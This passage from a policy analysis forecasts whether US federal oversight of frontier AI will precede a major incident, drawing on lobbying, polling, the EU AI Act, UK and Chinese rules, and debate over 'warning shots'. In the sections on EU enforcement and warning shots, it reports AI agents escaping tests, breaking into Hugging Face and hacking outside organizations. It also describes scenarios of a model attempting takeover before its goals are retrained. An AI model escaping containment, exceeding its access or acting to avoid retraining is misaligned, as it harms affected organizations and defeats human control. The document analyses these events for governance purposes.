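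The other explanation is that some developers really want binding rules. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but a law would slow all the American labs together. Even a developer that cares mostly about profit might prefer such a law if it thinks an accident at a careless competitor would bring down the whole industry.

A company also risks little by asking for a law that the president opposes. In late 2026 it could call for strict regulation, get good press and expect Donald Trump to veto any bill. Support that put its own business at risk would be a better test. For example, the company could endorse a particular bill that lets states pass stricter rules, lobby Republican senators for it, and keep lobbying when the text starts to interfere with a product launch.

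On present evidence, each explanation fits different companies and investors. Andreessen and Horowitz want weak national rules to replace state rules. Anthropic seems to want real federal oversight, though its lobbyists have tried to shape that oversight to suit the company. OpenAI's call for requirements is too general to show which explanation fits OpenAI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

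David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of the AI companies often mean instead that large firms ask for rules they can afford to follow so that smaller rivals cannot compete.

The argument is serious because an audit or a license costs roughly the same whether a developer has ten customers or ten million, which makes it a bigger burden for a small company. Slow licensing also protects companies that already have a product on the market. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat whom Earle quotes in connection with Anthropic, said, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." A new regulator would also have to hire or consult the few people who understand frontier models, and most of them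 work for the leading labs or used to.

Supporters of regulation reply that the rules would burden the companies asking for them. No start-up would come near the strictest tier of the July FRONTIER Act, for example. The wait Amodei proposes would also set the leading labs back most, because they are the ones whose new models could speed up their own research.

This answers the complaint about start-ups but not the rest of the charge. A company approaching the threshold would still face new costs just as it became a real competitor. The reply also depends on the thresholds staying high, and Amodei's plan is not yet a bill with thresholds anyone can check. Congress could deal with much of this by funding the regulator properly, setting deadlines for its decisions and restricting officials from moving straight to the companies they oversee.

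The charge is less persuasive because Sacks himself backed the 2025 moratorium, which would have benefited the same large companies by freeing them from state rules. Leading the Future's donors are also rich investors and executives who want a federal law that suits them. Disqualifying proposals for self-interest would rule out nearly all of them.

Safety advocates have almost the opposite worry from Sacks, who objects to rules so burdensome that only the incumbents could comply with them. Critics of Anthropic's October draft objected that its rules would barely affect the incumbents. Weak rules are the more immediate danger to independent oversight, because a company that helps write its own rules has many chances to soften them.

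### The text is still open

In early December, members of Congress were still working on the text of the most important bills. Lobbyists can have a lot of influence at this stage for very little money. They know the subject better than most congressional staff, and they can offer wording that solves a real problem while helping their client.

Softening a bill doesn't always make oversight less likely to come first. A federal law with small penalties and a slow emergency procedure would still count if it required outside audits, and those concessions might win the Republican votes that a stricter bill lacks. Company lobbying would delay oversight if it split the bill's supporters over preemption or removed the compulsory check. Changing "shall" to "may" in a requirement that developers hire an outside auditor would be enough to drop the bill from level two of the ladder to level one, and lobbying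 disclosures wouldn't show who had asked for the change.

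## Does public opinion make a law likelier?

Polls leave little doubt that voters want AI companies under tighter control, but most voters get their say on election day, while lobbyists have access to members of Congress all year. It is much less clear how many voters would vote a senator out over the issue, and senators have to guess that number before deciding whether a frontier AI bill is worth a fight with President Trump.

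### Support for outside checks

Two polls from late September 2026 had no sponsor with a stake in the answer. For one, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both parties said too quickly (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans).

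Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults in the same week and found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said companies should slow down. That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

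Several pollsters have asked about independent testing or approval before release. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Gallup asked who should test AI systems. Two advocacy groups that favor regulation also ran polls. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports one by the AI Policy Institute, and The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports one by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The last column of the table matches each poll to the closest level of the oversight ladder.

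| Poll | Proposal | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose | Two |
| Verasight, July 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support | Two |
| Gallup | Independent experts run safety tests before release | 72% agree | Two, if compulsory |
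| AI Policy Institute, in the Star-Telegram | Formal government review before wide release | 68% support (Democrats 76%, Republicans 64%) | Three |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, in The Hill, May 2026 | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or none | Republican voters: 71% mandatory, 17% voluntary, 12% none | Two or three |
| Verasight, July 2026 | Federal authority to block a risky system | 80% support | Four |

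The advocacy groups' results are no more favorable to oversight than Quinnipiac's, so their sponsorship probably didn't distort much.

Government review gets less support than independent review. Different pollsters asked the two questions, so part of that gap may be accidental, but it fits with other findings on trust in government. In a poll reported by Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reviews many surveys and concludes that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI on their own.

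The public trusts AI companies even less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Verasight's poll, 43 percent said that regulations drafted by industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9 percent said they mainly protect the public. An outside auditor seems to address both kinds of distrust. Support might be lower if respondents were told that the developer picks and pays the auditor, as it does in Illinois and under the Joint Commitment.

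### How the wording changes the answers

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds that more Americans view AI negatively than positively in all five. The size of the majority depends on which answers a survey offers. Pew Research Center lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and in its latest survey 37 percent did, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited.

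Offering a middle answer can also shrink a party's lead. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42 percent of registered voters said Democrats would do a better job on AI, and 29 percent said Republicans would. People who saw no difference had to volunteer that answer. In the AP-NORC poll from the same month, 39 percent said neither party could be trusted on AI, and Democrats led by 2 points instead of 13.

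Opponents of regulation often cite competition with China. Sixty-nine percent of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China is important, and 81 percent put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Many people evidently want both, and Quinnipiac did not ask them to choose between the two.

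In an AP-NORC poll that asked about several goals separately, about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between caution and speed, in a question that named China, about eight in ten chose caution. TIME reported a similar result from an earlier AI Policy Institute poll. The argument that caution would help China doesn't seem to have persuaded the public, though it may persuade senators.

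Support for regulation is hard to interpret when a poll question also mentions jobs. In Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, published by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 81 percent of voters called it essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". A truck driver who fears losing work to a self-driving truck would call such a plan important even with no view on frontier model audits.

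Support also falls quickly when a question names a personal cost. A Politico poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found that 37 percent would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the center added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. The trade-off in the AI safety questions is slower AI development, which most respondents would never see on a bill. Support for audits might drop if people thought they would delay a cancer drug or raise the price of a chatbot.

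### Three years of high concern

The table uses figures from Pew Research Center, which has asked the same question since 2021. Its figures are therefore the best guide to change over time.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
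| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and concern has been flat since then. That concern was not enough to produce a federal law. Congress had time to write one, but the House instead voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing theirs. The bills became much stricter during 2026 while Pew's figure rose by two points, so something other than the level of concern must have changed.

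Concern about AI may have grown stronger. The share of voters who told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years, to 63 percent in December 2025. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2025), 77 percent were concerned that AI would take American workers' jobs, up 9 points since June 2023. Pew's latest survey came before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't show how people reacted to that.

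Public confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has barely changed since Fox News began asking about it in 2023, which is awkward for supporters of a federal regulator.

### Are the parties drifting apart?

A bill needs Republican votes in the Senate, so the views of Republican voters matter more than the national average. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, calls partisan differences "negligible". The institute reports that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered, and preempting state laws performed worst of the proposals tested.

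Since at least the summer, the parties have been more divided over AI's pace and danger than over an off switch. In a poll from around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap between the parties on a similar question was 22 points. Also in September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

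These polls used different questions, so they don't prove that Republicans changed their minds. But both September polls came shortly after Trump called existential risk from AI a "hoax", and some Republicans may have followed him. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz argues in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often pick a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. If that is happening here, Trump can lower Republican support for a law by continuing to attack it, which would reduce the pressure on Republican senators to vote for it.

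### Wanting a law and voting on it

Political scientists distinguish preference, which is what people want, from salience, which is how much an issue matters to them compared with others. The clearest evidence on salience is a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last on a list of 13 issues those voters said they cared about. The poll was for an organization that Alex Bores had just launched after losing his congressional primary, and the group had good reason to hope for a higher ranking.

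AI is understandably a low priority for people who are short of money. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked which kind of change Americans would most like to see, and 65 percent chose changes related to basic economic needs, such as health care and the cost of groceries. AI could become a higher priority if people came to see it as an economic issue, but they might then want protection for jobs more than audits of frontier models.

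AI looks far more important to voters when pollsters ask about it directly. In Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters, 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That figure is probably a poor guide to how they would vote, because the question covered only one issue. Taxes or immigration could still lead a Republican who wants guardrails to vote for a senator who opposes them.

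Gun laws show that even a very popular proposal can fail to become law. In 2013, polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun buyers, but the main Senate proposal to expand the checks got 54 votes and needed 60. The usual explanation is that opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to base their vote on the issue.

AI oversight is easier for a senator to support than gun control because no large group of ordinary voters would punish a vote for audits. The likely punishment is an advertising campaign by an AI super PAC or an angry post from Trump. A senator who fears neither can vote for a bill at little risk at home. But voting against it is nearly as safe, because few voters make the issue a priority.

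### Does policy follow opinion?

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied several hundred shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed afterward, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time.

Martin Gilens and Page were much less optimistic three decades later. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) covers 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of affluent people and organized interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. Even proposals that 80 percent of the public favored were adopted only about 43 percent of the time.

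Critics dispute what this shows about the power of the rich. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien point out that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those proposals. When the two groups disagreed, affluent Americans got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income Americans 47 percent. The average citizen may therefore have more influence than Gilens and Page thought, or may just happen to agree with influential people.

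The dispute doesn't affect the 43 percent, which is a more useful starting point for a popular proposal than the 2 percent of all bills that become law. But 43 percent is probably too high for AI oversight in the Congress that meets in January. Gilens and Page gave each proposal four years to pass, while this Congress has only two and will work under the threat of a veto. However, oversight has some support inside the industry it would regulate, which popular regulations often lack.

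Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and policy on 39 issues in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Salience was among the strongest influences on whether it did. Policy is therefore less likely to follow the majority on an issue that ranks thirteenth out of thirteen in salience, even with 86 percent support.

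### The data center votes

On November 3, 2026, voters showed that they can beat the AI industry when they decide directly. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites a CNBC count of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, many of them restricting construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents of the data centers cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

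Polls had pointed the same way, although the level of opposition varied. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49 percent against new data centers in their area and 21 percent in favor, with the rest neutral. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September.

Public opinion decided these contests because voters could determine the result directly. A town can vote down a data center without 60 senators or a president's signature. The harm would also affect residents personally, and they could picture the building and the higher electricity bill. And because a developer needs local permission to build, opponents could win just by refusing it.

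Frontier model safety has none of these advantages. The United States has no national referendum. About half the states let citizens put proposed laws on the ballot, so voters in California could in principle require audits themselves, but a state law would not count as "oversight first". The benefit of an audit is a disaster that doesn't happen, which is hard to campaign on. Supporters also have to get a new law passed, and developers can keep releasing models in the meantime.

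The votes showed politicians in both parties that opposing the AI industry can win elections, which may make members of Congress more willing to support audits. But those members could satisfy most of these voters by limiting data centers or capping electricity prices, without regulating frontier models.

Public opinion therefore probably makes a law somewhat more likely before 2029, mainly by making it politically safe for legislators to vote for one. It could matter more in the next presidential election. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll, published by Transformer in December 2026, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A candidate who promised a slowdown and won would remove the threat of a veto, but not before January 2029.

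## Could Europe or an international body act first?

The European Union has already acted. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, lets officials in Brussels examine the most capable American models and, in extreme cases, take them off the European market. Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026, before any major AI incident. The forecast requires a US federal law or an international agreement that the United States has joined, so the EU's powers don't settle it, though no American state or federal body has comparable power over a frontier developer.

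### What the AI Act requires

The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, secure them against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the European Commission, the EU's executive. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies outside the EU that sell there.

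The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the details, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must pay particular attention to four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they must develop scenarios of how it could occur in the real world.

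The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, but the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer can skip them if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Both exemptions could matter a lot, because developers release new versions every few months, many of which will look similar to the last one, and qualified evaluators are scarce.

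Signing the Code is voluntary. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta still has to obey the Act and can expect more questions from the Commission than signatories get. Signatories can still be penalized. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that following a code creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

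### What Brussels can do

Before August, European officials mostly depended on companies to offer them access. In June, for example, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to reduce a risk. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the last power includes restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

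The EU's rules for evaluations are strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets officials ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer may forbid its auditor from taking notes.

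The Commission chooses the experts. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, or have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't dismiss one. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that Alphabet's maximum would exceed €9 billion. Even a developer with $500 million in revenue could owe €15 million, while the fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois is at most $1 million.

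The AI Office's weak point is its small staff. It had 145 people in July 2026, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed adding 38 people, subject to the 2027 budget. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, who can trigger an evaluation by alerting the office to a systemic risk. An alert needs only a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Still, examining one frontier model properly could occupy much of the safety team for weeks, and about half a dozen companies keep releasing new ones.

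### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The delay to Europe's AI Act reported in headlines affects a different part of the law. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

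The Omnibus did not change the August 2, 2026 start date for enforcement against general-purpose models. Under an older grace period, models already on sale when the duties began in August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply (Dawn, 2025). This exempts very few of today's frontier models, because developers have replaced most of the models it covers.

### Enforcement so far

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. On September 11, after several AI agents had broken out of tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that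 Regnier also said the Commission could recall models if necessary.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December, the Commission had announced no fine and no restriction on any model.

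Incident reporting has gone worse. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a software distribution service (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The duty to report already applied in May, but the power to impose fines did not. The Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be before developers must report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face but might not have to report future incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies in practice still decide how, when and what to report.

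It is also disputed whether the Act covers these incidents at all. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the escapes. The Commission replies that a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori sees no consensus, because the Act is product legislation and some of these models were not yet products.

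The Commission probably has the stronger argument on risk assessment, since release day is too late for a developer to start assessing a model. Its position on remedies is weaker, because recalling a model that nobody can buy achieves nothing, and a company can always reply that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

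### Does this count as oversight of US developers?

Europe could act first under the general definition of independent oversight, because American developers don't control the EU's AI Office and can't dismiss it, and the office can demand evidence and act on what it finds. On the oversight ladder, the EU's AI Act reaches level four within the European market. It doesn't fully meet level three, because the Commission may test a model but doesn't have to test each one before release.

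So if European law counts, oversight came first. The EU enacted it in June 2024, two years before Illinois required audits.

European law still doesn't seem enough to settle the question, because the EU can't stop a company from training a model in Texas, using it internally or selling it to Americans. If the AI Office found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it could pull the model from the European market, but a terrorist in Ohio could still use it. The forecast therefore excludes European law.

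### Can Europe change what American companies do at home?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies often apply EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Frontier models fit this pattern quite well, because training a separate European model would be very expensive and the results of testing a model's biological knowledge for EU regulators apply to the same model everywhere. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has described how its existing safety work lines up with the Code.

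But the effect is much stronger for testing than for restrictions, because a developer still knows an evaluation's result when it sells the model elsewhere, while it can easily avoid a restriction by blocking European users. In 2024 Meta held back a new Llama model from the EU, citing the regulatory environment, and Apple delayed several AI features there. A developer could do the same with a model that worried the AI Office, losing some European revenue but still selling the model everywhere else.

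The US government may also push back. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025, the State Department had barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped write Europe's platform rules, from entering the United States. Export controls would be a more direct way to push back. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals, who include nearly everyone at the AI Office. Similar controls could make it illegal for a company to give European evaluators the access that European law requires.

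This pressure makes a quick, severe penalty unlikely. The Commission opened its first case under its platform law, the Digital Services Act, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, the first large AI fine would come in late 2028. The Commission could order an emergency restriction sooner, but it would need to be confident in its evidence and willing to face the dispute that would follow.

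Europe may contribute most to a US oversight law by making one look less radical. If American developers submit their models to foreign inspectors for a year or two and keep releasing products, opponents of a US law will find it harder to argue to senators that inspection would cripple the industry. If the first year goes badly, however, that would help the opponents just as much.

### Britain and China

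Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, has some of the best government testers. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. It tests models under agreements with the companies, and no law lets it demand a model or delay a release. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Parliament has not enacted any, so Britain remains at level one.

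China has gone further with its own developers. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot that can influence opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials test the model and can keep it off the market. That puts China at levels three and four, at least formally.

China's tests mostly don't measure dangerous capabilities, though. The 2024 technical standard tells developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and much of it concerns political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could pass by refusing to discuss topics such as Tiananmen Square and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, including those it uses only internally. They have almost no effect on American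 frontier developers, which generally don't offer their chatbots there.

China's system weakens the argument, often made by opponents of a US law, that Chinese industry is free of regulation. Chinese companies already need official approval before they launch a chatbot.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Reaches US developers? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints | Yes, for models on the EU market | Four; three only when the office chooses to test |
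| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Yes, if they sign | One |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Yes, by agreement | One |
| China's 2023 rules | Internet regulator | Hardly, since few operate there | Three and four, mainly for content |

### The United Nations and the two big powers

No current United Nations effort comes close to an agreement that requires outside checks. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI each year and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, and neither body can require a company to hand over documents.

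The United States opposed even that. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

A deal between the United States and China would matter more, because their companies build nearly all of the leading models. Officials from the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of 2026, the two governments have not announced an agreement to let anyone inspect a frontier model.

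On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in September that she would bring the leading labs together to discuss pacing.

The letter's request is modest but sensible. Neither the United States nor China will agree to slow down unless it can check that the other has done so, and the tools for checking barely exist. But building them is only a first step, and the employees who signed the letter did not commit their employers to anything.

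### How long would an inspection agency take?

In 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with authority to inspect systems and require audits. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories included several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss.

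The atomic agency's own history isn't encouraging about speed.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| President Eisenhower proposes the agency | December 1953 | |
| Governments agree on its statute | October 1956 | 2 years 10 months |
| The statute takes effect | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| The agency approves its first inspection rules | January 1961 | 7 years 1 month |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | March 1970 | 16 years 3 months |

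Eisenhower's proposal also followed an earlier attempt, an American plan for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected in 1946. If a president proposed an AI agency in January 2027 and governments moved at the pace they did after Eisenhower's proposal, they would agree on a statute in November 2029 and approve inspection rules in early 2034. The 2029 date is the relevant one for the forecast.

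The comparison with nuclear inspections may be too optimistic, because a model's weights are much easier to copy and hide than uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the powers that already had them largely exempted themselves. The equivalent powers in AI are the United States and China, the countries that an agency would most need to inspect.

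Frontier training needs enormous data centers and chips that very few manufacturers make, so inspectors would at least know where to look. Governments can also move fast once they agree. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and by July 1988 each country's inspectors were visiting the other's bases. Reaching that agreement had taken about six years of interrupted talks, though.

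A treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, though Trump could sign a less formal agreement with Xi without Senate approval. Such an agreement is probably the only international route to oversight before 2029, and its chance of succeeding is perhaps a few percent. Both presidents would have to want it, and a scare large enough to change their minds might already count as a major AI incident.

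## Do accidents and near misses usually bring regulation?

Many accounts of how AI oversight will arrive depend on a "warning shot". People who work on AI safety use the term for an incident or near miss alarming enough that people might act before something worse happens. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI applied the term to its own models' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. That break-in is the first serious test of whether a warning shot leads to AI oversight, but other technologies have a much longer record of accidents and near misses.

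### The hypothesis and its critics

The warning-shot hypothesis is that an AI system will fail visibly without causing a catastrophe, and that governments will then act in time to prevent one. But every failure might be either too small to notice or catastrophic. People might notice a smaller failure but not take it as evidence that worse could follow. Governments might also do nothing, or respond in ways that don't reduce the danger.

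Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, gave an early definition of a warning shot as an event that makes more than half of the previously skeptical or dismissive governments, AI researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world but takes over only North Korea. Kokotajlo doubted that this would happen, because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed, and a system in that range would probably wait.

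A commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought its standard for a warning was too high, since by that standard even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about pandemics. The commenter expected many smaller shocks, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI soldiers deserting.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives newer reasons to expect warning shots. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its current goals has less reason to wait before acting on them. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes a clumsy, partial attempt more likely. The post also argues that governments find it hard to justify rules against abstract dangers, and that after an incident advocates can ask for a response to something that has already happened. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who once said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger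 evidence of imminent, concrete danger". By November 2026 he was asking for a federal power to block training runs, although no major incident had occurred.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued against the idea that accidents usually bring regulation. His example was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and a laboratory accident may have caused it, so governments had a strong reason to restrict this research. Few researchers want to do it and no large industry backs it, yet governments didn't agree on a ban. AI does have a large industry behind it, so Soares expected a warning to achieve even less.

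One commenter replied that governments have often acted sensibly, sometimes before any harm occurred. Examples included repairing computers before the year 2000, tracking asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

Much of this dispute is about how good the response has to be. Soares was asking whether governments could handle the hardest version of the problem. The forecast only requires Congress to make frontier developers accept an outside check before a major incident. A scare that persuaded nine Republican senators but not most skeptics would fail Kokotajlo's test, yet it might be enough to pass a law.

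*Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, rejects the idea that governments need a disaster to act on AI. It argues that politicians could usually wait for one because their own lives weren't at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The post compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The comparison is awkward because those governments responded by trying to build the bomb.

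The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as an open question what makes warning shots lead to effective change. Political scientists have studied a general version of this question for about forty years.

### How attention becomes law

John Kingdon set out the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy. He described three "streams" that run through government mostly independently of each other. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have already worked out. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials think the public mood is.

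A policy window opens when the three come together. The solution often exists before the problem gets noticed. Somebody who has been pushing a proposal for years, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, attaches it to a problem that has suddenly drawn attention. Legislators then have to act before attention moves elsewhere. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea to an older "garbage can" theory of organizations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision exist separately and combine unpredictably.

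A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. AI oversight already has several bills in the policy stream, and its main obstacles are in the politics stream. A frightening incident could shift the politics too, but only by changing what President Trump and a few Republican senators want or fear.

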